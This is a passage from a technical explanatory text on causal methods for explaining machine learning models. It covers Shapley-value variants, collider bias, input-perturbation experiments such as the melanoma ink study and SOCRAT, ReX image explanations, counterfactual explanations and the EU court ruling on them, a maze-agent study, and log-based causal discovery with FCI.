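3. Record how much the average output changes at each step, and average these changes over all the orders.
4. Give each feature the total credit of its outgoing arrows.

In Sun and colleagues' main example, X1 is a random number between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus another such number, and the model returns the larger of X1 and X2. For the record X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, causal Shapley values credit X1 with 3/4 and X2 with 5/4, while DAG-SHAP credits them with 3/2 and 1/2. Sun and colleagues prefer the DAG-SHAP result because half of X2's value came from X1.

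The size of the difference depends on an odd choice of starting point. Sun and colleagues start from an output of 0 but average over random values at the later steps. If we start from the model's average output, which is 1 here, causal Shapley values give 1/4 to X1 and 3/4 to X2, while DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each. DAG-SHAP still gives X1 more credit than causal Shapley values do, but it no longer ranks X1 above X2.

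DAG-SHAP reduces the weakness of asymmetric values but does not remove it. Suppose the model returns 1 when exactly one feature equals 1, and an arrow of zero strength is again added from X1 to X2. Three orders of the arrows are possible, and in two of them the arrow from X2 to the output comes after the arrow from X1 to the output. X1 therefore gets a credit of 1/6 and X2 gets 1/3, compared with 1/4 each without the added arrow.

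### Credit for the output and credit for the outcome

All these methods use causal relationships in the world, but they still explain the model's output. In the salary example, the causal Shapley values for Tom's prediction are about +5.9 for his degree and −1.9 for his lack of a penthouse, even though renting a penthouse would not raise his pay.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which X causes M and M causes Y. A model predicts M as 0.5X + 0.5Y. When both inputs equal 1, X gets a causal Shapley value of 0.375 and Y gets the remaining 0.125. Y is an effect of M, so changing Y changes the prediction but not M.

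*Do-Shapley* replaces the model's output with the outcome Y, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], and gives credit only to causes of the outcome. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) argues that interventional and conditional attribution both misrepresent the process that generated the data, because they ignore its causal structure. The criticism is fair if the purpose is to explain that process and not the model.

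### A feature that the model needs but the outcome does not depend on

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. A glucose reading of 125 would mean a probability of diabetes above 99 per cent if the patient had eaten nothing, but below 5 per cent after an average breakfast. A good model therefore predicts a lower probability of diabetes when the patient has eaten more carbohydrates. Someone who sees only the attribution might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

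We can simplify the example to show exactly what happens. Let Y be the severity of the disease, C the carbohydrates and G the glucose reading, each measured as a difference from its average. Y and C are independent and have the same distribution, and

G = Y + C

The best predictor of Y is f = G − C, which is always right. The model subtracts C because C contributes to the reading without being part of the disease. C alone is useless for predicting Y.

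G is a *collider*, a variable caused by two others. Even if the two causes are independent, they can be correlated among cases with the same value of the collider. For example, among patients with a reading of 3, those who ate more must be less ill. This *collider bias* makes the partial dependence plot for C slope downwards by one unit of Y for each unit of C, although the true effect is zero. The back-door formula does not apply because G is an effect of C.

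Take a patient with G = 3 and C = 2, so that Y = 1. An analyst who knows only G expects Y to be 1.5, since Y and C are equally likely to account for the reading. The methods give these credits:

| Method | Credit for G | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional attribution | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional attribution | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Causal Shapley values | 2 | −1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 | 0 |
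| DAG-SHAP | 1 | 0 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25 | 0 |

The interventional credits are correct for the model, which does subtract 2 for breakfast. Causal Shapley values also give C a negative credit, even though they use the right causal graph, because they include cases where C is set after G is fixed. DAG-SHAP gives C a credit of 2 for raising the glucose reading and −2 for the model's subtraction, which cancel.

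### How cc-Shapley removes collider bias

Martin and Haufe's own method, *cc-Shapley* (short for "causal context"), treats the feature under study differently from the rest. The analyst observes that feature but intervenes on the others:

φcc(Xⱼ) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)] )

The weights are Shapley's, and the sum again runs over the sets S that leave out Xⱼ. To find the credit for C, we need two comparisons:

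- With no other feature known, observing C leaves the expected value of Y at 0, because the two are independent.
- With G set to 3 from outside, observing C again changes nothing. The intervention removes the arrows into G, so the reading no longer depends on Y or C and no longer links them.

Both differences are 0, so C gets no credit. For G, the first comparison gives 1.5. The second gives 1, since a reading of 3 with C set to 2 means that Y = 1. The average is 1.25. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero credit if no open path in the causal graph connects it to the outcome. In exchange, they give up efficiency, so the credits here add up to 1.25 although the prediction is 1 above its average.

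Asymmetric values also give C no credit, but Martin and Haufe find them inconsistent in other cases. If Y causes M and M causes X, asymmetric values give X no credit, because X adds no information about Y once M is known. If X causes M and M causes Y, X comes first and gets credit. X alone helps to predict Y in both cases, and cc-Shapley always counts the information a feature provides alone.

Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley on a simulated diabetes dataset in which a high body mass index raises the risk of the disease. Ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective, and cc-Shapley values reversed this. Martin and Haufe also tested the method on real measurements of eight proteins with an established causal graph. For the protein PKC, ordinary values showed a mixed or negative relationship with the target protein, while cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relationship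 found when PKC is considered alone. The protein result is weaker evidence because nobody knows the correct credits for real data.

Credit from cc-Shapley does not show that a feature causes the outcome. The glucose reading gets 1.25 because it is evidence of diabetes, but changing the reading would not change the disease. In this example, do-Shapley gives both features zero. That is correct if the question is what would make the patient healthier, but useless to a doctor who wants to know which measurements help with diagnosis.

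Collider bias can also affect tests for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which women mostly applied to a more competitive department. They placed department before gender in the order, so that gender got credit only for what department left unexplained. Gender's credit was close to zero when admissions were fair and rose when unrecorded referrals favoured men. The simulation included no unrecorded trait that affected both the choice of department and the decision. In real admissions, academic preparation might be such a trait. Department would then be a collider, and gender could get credit even if the university ignored gender.

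### The same data with different arrows

To use cc-Shapley, an analyst must know the causal graph, including where the outcome belongs in it, and must assume that no confounder is missing. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge, although some methods can learn one from data under further assumptions. The calculation is also slow because it requires fitting two models for each feature and each set of other features.

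The graph is necessary because a different causal story can produce the same data as the glucose example. Let G be a worker's gross pay, C the deductions and Y the take-home pay, again as differences from their averages. Gross pay affects deductions, which vary around half of it, and take-home pay is what remains, so Y = G − C. If deductions vary in the right way, every combination of G, C and Y occurs just as often as it did among the patients. Y and C are still independent, because higher gross pay raises both by just enough to offset the amount by which deductions lower take-home pay.

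The best predictor is again G − C, and its partial dependence plot for C again has a slope of −1. This time the plot shows the true causal effect, since raising a worker's deductions by £1 lowers take-home pay by £1. Both back-door conditions hold because gross pay is a confounder and not an effect of deductions. The cc-Shapley credit for C changes from 0 to −0.25, because deductions still affect take-home pay when gross pay is set to 3. An analyst with only the model and the data could not tell whether C stood for the breakfast or the deductions.

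## Experiments that change a model's inputs

Surgeons often mark a patient's skin with violet ink before they remove a suspicious mole. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a 2018 experiment that tested whether this ink affects a neural network that estimates the probability that a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was trained on more than 120,000 images and had European approval as a medical device. The researchers photographed 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles with and without ink on the skin. They made a third set of images by cropping the ink out of the marked photographs, then ran the network on all three sets.

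| Photographs | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The network correctly classified 84.1 per cent of benign moles without ink, but only 45.8 per cent with it. The ink therefore affected the network's output, although it does not cause cancer. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was common in its training images of melanomas.

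Cropping raised the share to 97.2 per cent, better than for skin that was never inked, so it must have done more than remove the ink. It may also have helped by removing other distractions around the mole or by making the mole fill more of the picture. Comparing the first two rows is the better test of the ink's effect, because little else differed between those photographs.

### What a query can settle

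Running a model on a changed input is an experiment in the same sense as a clinical trial, but it allows a more direct comparison. Researchers cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at once, so they compare two groups and rely on random assignment to make them similar. An analyst can run a model on the same case twice, changing only one thing. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, that change must be the cause of any difference in the output. A confounder cannot be responsible, because the analyst decided which version had the change.

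The analyst has to choose which changes to try. The researchers found the problem with ink because they already suspected it. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and changing them one at a time would probably never have revealed the problem, since a single violet pixel makes little difference.

The size of an effect also depends on the units of the change. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to a risk score for each year of a patient's age and 0.1 for each point of blood pressure. Age has five times the effect per unit. But if patients at a clinic typically differ by 5 years in age and 40 points in blood pressure, those differences change the score by 2.5 and 4, respectively. Both comparisons are correct, but they rank the two features differently.

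Finally, the changed input may be unrealistic, which was the main problem with interventional attribution. The skin study largely avoided this because the researchers put real ink on real skin, and a clinic could easily have submitted the same photographs. Most other methods change the input with software, which makes unrealistic inputs harder to avoid.

### Which input words affect which output words

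Language is a difficult case, because deleting a word often leaves a sentence that nobody would write. Translation adds another difficulty, since the output is also a sentence and each of its words may have different causes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, proposed a method called SOCRAT that needs only the ability to query the model. It has four steps:

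1. Generate variants of the input sentence, usually 100 of them. An *autoencoder* does this with two neural networks. One turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the other turns such a list back into a sentence. Adding random noise to the numbers in between produces a similar sentence with some words changed.
2. Run the translation model on every variant and record its outputs.
3. For each word in the original translation, estimate how its appearance in the outputs depends on which of the original input words are present.
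4. Draw a graph that links input words to output words, and divide it into groups that have strong links inside them and weak links between them.

The third step uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no events. For output word j, the formula is

P(word j appears) = σ(θ₁ⱼz₁ + θ₂ⱼz₂ + … + θₙⱼzₙ)

where zᵢ is 1 if the variant contains input word i and 0 if it does not, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The coefficient θᵢⱼ measures the influence of input word i on output word j. A coefficient of 2, for example, means that the presence of the input word multiplies the odds of the output word by e², or about 7.4.

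These coefficients become the strengths of the links in the graph. Suppose that "students" has a link of 3.0 to the German word "Studenten" and 0.4 to "Unterricht", while "class" has a link of 2.5 to "Unterricht" and 0.2 to "Studenten". The method groups each word with its translation, because this cuts links with a total strength of 0.6, while the opposite pairing cuts links with a total of 5.5. The coefficients are uncertain with so few variants, so the method calculates a range for each one and searches for groups that would still be reasonable if some of the estimates were wrong. It presents the most self-contained groups first, so that a reader of a long translation can stop after a few.

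This experiment is less controlled than the one with ink, because several words may change at once. One published variant of "Students said they looked forward to his class" is "Producers said they looked forward to his cities". The regression can separate the effects of losing "students" and losing "class" if enough other variants lose only one of them. But it doesn't account for the new words, so if the autoencoder often replaced "class" with the same word, the regression would attribute that word's effects to the absence of "class".

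Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested the method on a task with known answers. As the black box, they used a pronunciation dictionary of about 130,000 English words, which maps letters to sounds. They labelled the correct links between letters and sounds by hand for 100 words. SOCRAT's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised program trained on the whole dictionary, which is a good result for a general method. However, they used real words with similar spellings as the variants, so they did not test whether the autoencoder produces suitable sentences.

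They then explained English-to-German translations by Microsoft's Azure service, their own neural network, and a native German speaker, whom they treated as a third black box. The three translated the sentence about the students differently, but the method found mostly the same two phrases in each. For the neural network, they compared the groups with its *attention weights*, numbers that represent how much it draws on each input word when it produces an output word. The groups and the weights broadly agreed in the example they show. They treat this only as an informal check, since attention weights don't directly measure cause and effect.

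Another test of SOCRAT used a deliberately mediocre dialogue system trained on film subtitles. The system gave a seemingly sensible answer, "I don't know", to the question "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" According to SOCRAT, the reply depended on little except "what" and "you", so the system had probably memorised a stock response to questions of that form.

In the second experiment, the researchers planted an error in the training data. They took about 6,000 pairs of English and French sentences in which the French used the informal *tu* for "you", and added "However" to the start of the English. They then trained a translation model on these and a million pairs that did not contain the word. SOCRAT found a strong link between "however" and *tu* in a new translation. When the researchers deleted "however" from the English sentence, the model switched to the formal register. This is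 the strongest evidence in the study, because a direct intervention confirmed what the regression had suggested.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also applied the method to gender in Azure's French translations. Azure used masculine forms to translate English sentences about doctors or talented people, and feminine forms for sentences about charming dancers. They think grammar does not explain the link from "doctor" to the masculine *ce* ("this"), but *ce* has to agree with the masculine noun *médecin*. The link from "charming" to *danseuse*, a female dancer, is better evidence of a stereotype, because the adjective should not determine the dancer's sex.

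Variants made with a little noise are natural but differ in only a word or two. A lot of noise makes them differ more, but it also produces sentences like "Students said attended navigate to work as deep", and a translation model's response to such a sentence may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

### The smallest part of an image that suffices

SOCRAT measures how strongly each part of an input affects the output. A different approach looks for the smallest part of an input that is enough by itself to produce the output. Its theory comes from work by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl on what it means for one event to cause another.

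The simplest definition is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. This fails when two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and one match would have been enough. The forest would have burned without the first match, and it would have burned without the second, so neither counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a more careful definition. A set of facts is an *actual cause* of an event if it meets three conditions:

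- The facts are true and the event happened.
- If the facts had been different, the event would not have happened, perhaps with some other things held as they actually were.
- No smaller set of these facts meets the second condition.

The two matches together are an actual cause of the fire, and each match is part of that cause. The phrase about holding other things fixed is for cases where one potential cause acts before another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But Billy's rock did not hit it, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause and his is not.

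In Halpern's sense, an explanation must also be sufficient. It is a minimal set of facts that would produce the event in every situation under consideration, and at least one of those facts must be part of an actual cause. For example, a model might return 1 if either of two features equals 1. If both equal 1 in a given record, the actual cause consists of both features, since both would have to change to alter the output. Each feature is also a complete explanation by itself, because it guarantees the output.

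For images, the facts are pixels. Chockler and Halpern prove that the requirement about actual causes is met automatically if changing some pixels leaves the others unchanged and a few technical conditions hold. Software then only needs to find a minimal sufficient set of pixels. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, built a tool called ReX to do this. It assigns each pixel a 1 if the pixel is visible and a 0 if a preset value covers it. It then looks for the smallest set of visible pixels with which the model returns its original label.

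Each pixel in a 224 by 224 picture can be shown or covered, which gives 2^50,176 combinations, too many for ReX to try. Instead, ReX covers parts of the image, estimates how responsible each part is for the label, and uses the results to decide which parts to examine more closely. It then runs the model to confirm that the chosen pixels are enough to produce the label, although a smaller set might exist. In tests on several collections of photographs, its explanations averaged 3 to 5 per cent of the image, and the one for a picture of a ladybird was less than 1 per cent. Chockler and colleagues report that ReX's explanations were smaller on average than those of any other black-box tool they tried.

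Chockler and colleagues argue that the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels are consistent with the assumption that pixels do not affect one another, because the correlations come from the objects in front of the camera. If someone pastes a coloured patch over part of a photograph, the remaining pixels keep their values. Janzing and colleagues drew the same distinction between a person's real address and the address in a record.

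A sufficient set of pixels is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model only has to rank the original label first. With 1,000 labels, the top label could have a probability barely above 0.1 per cent. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to study image classifiers, acknowledges that the model's confidence in the label is sometimes very low when it sees only these pixels.

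The result also depends on what covers the rest of the picture. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls explanations *single-context* if they are sufficient when all the other pixels are covered. Suppose a few red and black pixels are enough for the label "ladybird" on a blank background. If we uncover the flower the insect is sitting on, but not the rest of the insect, the model might switch to "daisy", and those pixels would no longer be sufficient.

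An image can also contain several regions that are each enough for the model to give the same label, just as either feature was enough in the earlier example. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) is about such images. These images complicate a common test of explanations, which deletes the pixels an explanation ranks as most important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. If a second region can support the label, confidence may hardly fall, even though the explanation is correct. Chockler and colleagues argue that this test measures the model's behaviour on certain kinds of image more than the quality of an explanation.

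Chockler and colleagues are less convincing when they count it in ReX's favour that its explanations overlap little with the background. Some models do rely on the background, and an accurate explanation of the skin classifier's false alarms would have to include the ink. They agree that a good explanation should show what the model uses, even if people find it strange.

### Changing whole properties

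A doctor might want to know whether a classifier responds to the uneven border of a mole, but the pixels that make up the border differ from image to image. Sani and colleagues had the same difficulty with the shape of a bird's wing, so they used images that people had already labelled. Researchers can instead run an experiment with generative models, which produce new images.

An analyst can train an autoencoder on photographs of moles so that each photograph corresponds to a short list of numbers. Ideally, each number controls one property, such as the border or the colour. To test a mole classifier, the analyst changes one number, turns the list back into a picture and runs the classifier on it. If the output changes, the property that the number controls affects the output. The analyst still has to look at the pictures and decide what that property is. If uneven borders usually occurred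 with dark colours in the training images, one number may control both, and the experiment cannot show which one affected the output.

### Computing a counterfactual explanation

Counterfactual explanations look for a change that alters the output, where ReX looked for pixels that preserve it. Chockler and Halpern describe two well-known methods, one by Wachter and colleagues (2017) and another called DiCE, as searching for inputs that give a different output with the smallest changes to the features. We can write such a search as finding the input x′ that minimises

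λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is large when the model's output is far from y′, and the second measures the distance between the new input and x. A computer can start at x, make small changes that reduce the total, and increase λ until the output reaches y′. If it can calculate the slope of f, it can use the slope to choose those changes. Otherwise it can try changes, query the model, and keep the ones that reduce the total.

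The answer depends on how we define the distance d. Suppose a lender calculates a score, in thousands of pounds, as

score = income − 2 × debt

and approves loans for scores of 20 or more. An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, so her score is 10. She could reach 20 with £10,000 more income or £5,000 less debt. Suppose also that applicants typically differ from one another by £20,000 in income and by £5,000 in debt.

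| Counterfactual | Distance in pounds | Distance in typical differences |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £40,000, same debt | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Debt of £5,000, same income | 5,000 | 1 |

The smaller change is to debt if we measure in pounds, but to income if we measure in typical differences. If we instead add the squares of the changes in pounds, the nearest solution changes both features, to an income of £32,000 and a debt of £6,000. All three explanations are true of the model, and the lender's choice of distance determines which one the applicant receives.

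A small change to an input is not always informative. For an image classifier, the nearest picture with a different label may differ from the original in ways nobody can see. With personal records, the search may return a combination of features that nobody has, or an impossible change, such as a lower age. Analysts can rule out such answers by limiting which features may change and by how much. The resulting explanation is usually one short sentence, but people may not be able to use it to predict the model's other decisions.

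### When following the explanation does not work

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been £40,000. She finds a job at that salary, applies again and is rejected. The explanation was correct for the debt she had when she first applied, but her debt had changed by the time she applied again.

In this example, people who earn more also borrow more. For each extra pound of income, they take on 30p of debt:

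debt = 0.3 × income + personal circumstances

We can apply Pearl's three steps. First, we infer the applicant's circumstances from her record. Her income of £30,000 accounts for £9,000 of debt, but she owes £10,000, so her circumstances add £1,000. Second, we set her income to £40,000. Third, we calculate that her debt rises to £13,000 and her score to 40 − 26 = 14, still too low. She would need an income of £55,000, at which her debt would be £17,500 and her score exactly 20.

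The dependence can also help her. If extra income helped her to pay off debt at the same rate of 30p in the pound, each extra £1,000 would add 1.6 to her score instead of 0.4, and she would need only £6,250 more. She would then need to earn less than the advised £40,000.

Paying off £5,000 of debt works as the explanation suggests, because debt does not affect income in this example. It might not work if the applicant raised the money by selling the van she needs for her job. To give reliable advice, the lender would have to know how the features affect one another in the world, which it cannot learn by querying the model. When the applicant really does earn more but the decision stays the same, the problem is the opposite of the one with cough drops and dummy credit cards.

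### What the EU Court of Justice decided

In 2025 a European court considered what companies must tell people about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had told her little more than her score and that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

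A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what more the company had to provide. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice answered that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough.

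The Court said that the Vienna court *could* find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that this "could in particular be appropriate". The Court's statement appears in its reasoning but not in its formal ruling. Companies therefore have no general duty to provide counterfactual explanations, and national courts decide whether one is adequate in a given case.

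According to the Court, the right exists mainly so that people can give their views on a decision and challenge it. A counterfactual explanation suits that purpose even if acting on it would not change the outcome. But the Court did not say which changes a company should report or how it should measure them. So the lender in the earlier example could mention only income, and an applicant whose debt was recorded incorrectly would not learn that debt mattered.

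The company must also explain the assessment it actually used. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good, but the refusal was based on the opposite assessment. If the Vienna court confirms this difference, the company must explain how it reached the result behind the refusal. If it claims that its method is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

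### An agent in a maze

The models described so far return an output and stop, but an *agent* takes a series of actions, each of which can affect what it encounters next. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, uses six cases of agents in simple computer-generated worlds to show that analysts need experiments as well as observation.

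In one case, an agent starts at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and earns a reward by reaching a pill at the end of the left or right arm. The floor is either grass or sand. In the ordinary mazes, the floor type always indicates which side the pill is on, so an agent could succeed by looking for the pill or by looking at the floor. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only on these mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

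To tell the agents apart, they started with an ordinary maze and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other side. In a separate set of trials, they changed the floor at random. They estimated the probability that each agent would go left from 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left in an ordinary maze | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Analysts set the pill's position to the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
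| Analysts set the floor to the type that goes with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |

The agents are identical in the first row. The other rows show that A follows the floor and B follows the pill. (The report's text pairs sand with the left arm and its table pairs grass with it, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

Two formulas show why more observation would not have helped. Let T be the arm that the agent chooses, R the position of the pill and F the type of floor, and let *l* stand for left. The probability in the first row is

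P(T = l | R = l) = Σ P(T = l | F = f, R = l) × P(F = f | R = l)

and the back-door formula gives the probability in the second row as

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ P(T = l | F = f, R = l) × P(F = f)

where both sums run over the two types of floor. The formulas differ only in the weights at the end. In ordinary mazes, one type of floor always accompanies a pill on the left, so it gets a weight of 1 in the first formula and the other type gets 0. In the second formula, each type gets a weight of about one half. The analysts therefore need to know what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor is the type that usually goes with the right. This never happens in an ordinary maze, so an analyst could watch a million successful runs without finding out.

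An agent that follows only the floor would go left in about half of the runs in the second row, which is close to A's 0.536. Moving the pill was enough to show that A was not following it. Déletang and colleagues had to suspect the floor and test it to learn what A followed instead, and they warn that finding the responsible feature can be much harder than discovering the problem. The difference between the agents matters only if the floor and the pill don't always match in use.

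Experiments like this need a model that analysts can run again. In another of the six cases, Déletang and colleagues suppose that analysts have seen an agent only once, when one of two gates was open and the agent collected a red pill from the room behind it. They ask whether the agent would have chosen red if the other gate had been open. To answer without rerunning the agent, they assume that it prefers either red or green, with equal probability, and train one agent of each kind for comparison. This gives a probability of 0.992 that the agent would have chosen red again. The figure depends on the assumption about what kinds of agent exist, and they conclude that analysts who know nothing about similar agents cannot make meaningful claims about what an agent would have done.

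## Studies that use only recorded inputs and outputs

An auditor who has only a log of a model's past inputs and outputs can compare recorded cases but can't change an input and see whether the output changes. Outside auditors are often in this position, because companies regard their models as trade secrets. Sani and colleagues describe a case from 2020 in which users of Google's Vision service, which labels photographs automatically, found that it had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun" and one in a light-skinned hand "electronic device". Something else in the photographs might have explained the difference, but when someone recoloured the dark-skinned hand beige, the label changed to "monocular". Sani and colleagues treat the recolouring as an intervention on skin colour. An auditor with only the log would have to rely on comparisons like the one between the two original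 photographs.

### When the log contains every input

In the salary example, rerunning the model reduced the gap between penthouse renters and everyone else from 10 to 6. An analyst who cannot rerun the model can still find the gap of 6 from the log, where 75 per cent of penthouse renters and 25 per cent of the others hold a degree. The analyst weights the records so that each group has the same share of degree holders as the whole population, 35 per cent.

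Each of the 15 renters with a degree then counts as 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47 of a person, and each of the 5 without one counts as 0.65/0.25, or 2.6 people. The weighted averages are

- renters: 0.35 × 34 + 0.65 × 26 = 28.8
- others: 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 20 = 22.8

and the gap is 6, exactly as if the analyst had intervened.

In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) propose a way to explain any model from its recorded inputs and outputs. They treat each input in turn like a drug in a medical study. They weight the records so that this input is unrelated to the other inputs, estimate its average effect on the output, and set the estimate to zero if it is not statistically significant.

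Methods that use only recorded inputs and outputs assume that no unrecorded variable affects both the input and the output. Medical researchers can never be sure that this is true, but it is true for a machine learning model if the log contains every input, because nothing else determines the output.

A second assumption, that each value of an input occurs with every combination of the other inputs' values, causes more trouble. In the salary log, 5 renters without degrees represent 13 people, so a single odd record could distort the result. If every renter had a degree, no weighting could separate the effects of the two features.

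Khademi and Honavar conjecture that a large enough sample of inputs and outputs would reveal as much as a causal model built from a neural network's internal structure, but this depends on which inputs are in the sample. For example, no one could use a log of ordinary mazes, however long, to tell the agent that followed the floor from the one that followed the pill. Khademi and Honavar also say that their method suits analysts who can test a model on inputs of their choice, but those analysts could simply change one input at a time instead.

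An input can also affect a model's output and still have an average effect of zero. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two unrelated features, X1 and X2, equals 1, and each feature equals 1 in half of the records. Changing X1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when X2 is 0 and lowers it when X2 is 1, so the average effect of X1 is zero.

Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, measure effects separately in each situation. They first search for the features that directly affect the output. The effect of feature Xᵢ is then

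P(Ŷ = 1 | Xᵢ = 1, p) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Xᵢ = 0, p)

where p stands for particular values of the other direct causes. In the example, the effect of X1 is +1 when X2 is 0 and −1 when X2 is 1. However, the search might discard both features before it reaches this step, because neither is associated with the output by itself. Li and colleagues therefore also test common combinations as if they were single features. The combination "X1 = 1 and X2 = 0" would pass this test, since the output is 1 in every record that has it and in only a third of the rest.

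The search is fast because an output does not cause the inputs that produced it. Any direct link between a feature and the output must run from the feature to the output, so there is no need to work out how the features affect one another. The method is limited to features with two values, and it assumes that the log includes every common cause.

### When the log describes the inputs in other words

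That last assumption is hard to defend for photographs. The auditor's log contains labels for each picture, such as the shape of a bird's wing, instead of pixels, and no list of labels is complete. For example, the output may depend on lighting that nobody recorded. Sani and colleagues work through a case in which leaving out one property makes another's Shapley value zero, even though the model depends on both.

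Their solution is an algorithm called *FCI* (Fast Causal Inference), which allows for unrecorded common causes. It is a method of *causal discovery*, which means inferring a causal graph from patterns of association in data, in this case *conditional independences*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they are unrelated among cases that have the same value of the third.

For example, the salary model without its penthouse term still predicts higher salaries for penthouse renters on average. But it predicts 28 for everyone with a degree and 20 for everyone without one, whatever their housing, so the output is independent of the penthouse given the degree.

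FCI works in four steps:

1. Draw a link between every pair of variables.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, first in the whole dataset and then among cases matched on one other variable, on two, and so on. If any test finds independence, delete the link and note which variables were matched. These are the *separating set*.
3. Find every trio in which A and C both have a link to B but not to each other. If B is not in the separating set of A and C, draw arrowheads pointing into B on both links.
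4. Apply further rules to work out other arrowheads that follow from these.

The third step identifies colliders. If B caused both A and C, or lay on the causal path from one to the other, A and C would be related through B and would become independent only after matching on B. Since they are independent without matching on B, both arrows must point into B, which makes it a collider. *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* points out that FCI uses the first separating set it finds. One mistaken test can therefore make several arrows point the wrong way.

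FCI can rule out a hidden common cause when it finds a different pattern, which *Causal Discovery in Radiographic Markers of Knee Osteoarthritis* calls the "Y" structure. A and C both point into B, and both are independent of D once we match on B. If B and D had a hidden common cause, matching on B would create a link between A and D through collider bias. There is no such link, so B must affect D.

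Sani and colleagues add one fact that FCI can't learn from the data, which is that a classifier's output does not change what is in the picture. Every link between a property and the output must therefore have an arrowhead at the output, which leaves these possibilities:

| Link in the graph | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Property → output | The property is a cause of the output |
| Property ↔ output | The property is not a cause, but something unrecorded affects both |
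| Property o→ output | The property is a cause, or something unrecorded affects both, or both are true |
| No link | The two are independent, at least after matching on some of the other properties |

### A simulation with a cause left out

The first version of this study, which used bars, circles and rectangles, left some doubt about what the neural network responded to, and the version published in 2025 removes most of it. For the 2025 version, Sani and colleagues generated images that could contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, a circle and a triangle, and gave each image a yes-or-no label. Both kinds of bar were more common in images labeled yes. Circles were unrelated to the label, and triangles were more common in images with a circle or a horizontal bar.

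They trained a network on 2,500 images to recognise the four shapes, then used 20,000 more to fit a simple formula that predicted the label from the shapes the network detected. They could read the formula and confirm that the output depended only on the two bars. The combined model was right for 77.89 per cent of images, close to the maximum of about 78.1 per cent implied by their published probabilities. Those probabilities also imply that the best possible model would answer yes only when both bars were present.

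Next, they hid the horizontal bars from the analysis, as if nobody had thought to label them, and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the output. FCI marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the output. It correctly joined the triangle to the output with a two-headed arrow, which means that something unrecorded affected both.

We can see how FCI reached this result by calculating what the log would contain if the model were the best one possible. The output would be yes for 62 per cent of images with a triangle and 22 per cent of those without, so triangles look important. The circles show that they are not:

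| Images | Share with a triangle | Share with the output "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| With a circle | 53% | 36% |
| Without a circle | 30% | 36% |

Circles make triangles more common, but images with circles get yes answers just as often as images without them. If triangles accounted for the gap between 62 and 22 per cent, images with circles would get about 10 percentage points more yes answers. This comparison is a natural experiment on the effect of triangles, and it doesn't require querying the model.

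No recorded shape does for the vertical bar what the circle does, so FCI could only identify the bar as a possible cause. Logs of real photographs may not contain a variable as useful as the circle. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the method's conclusions can be weak when the data cannot rule out confounding.

### Birds and chest X-rays

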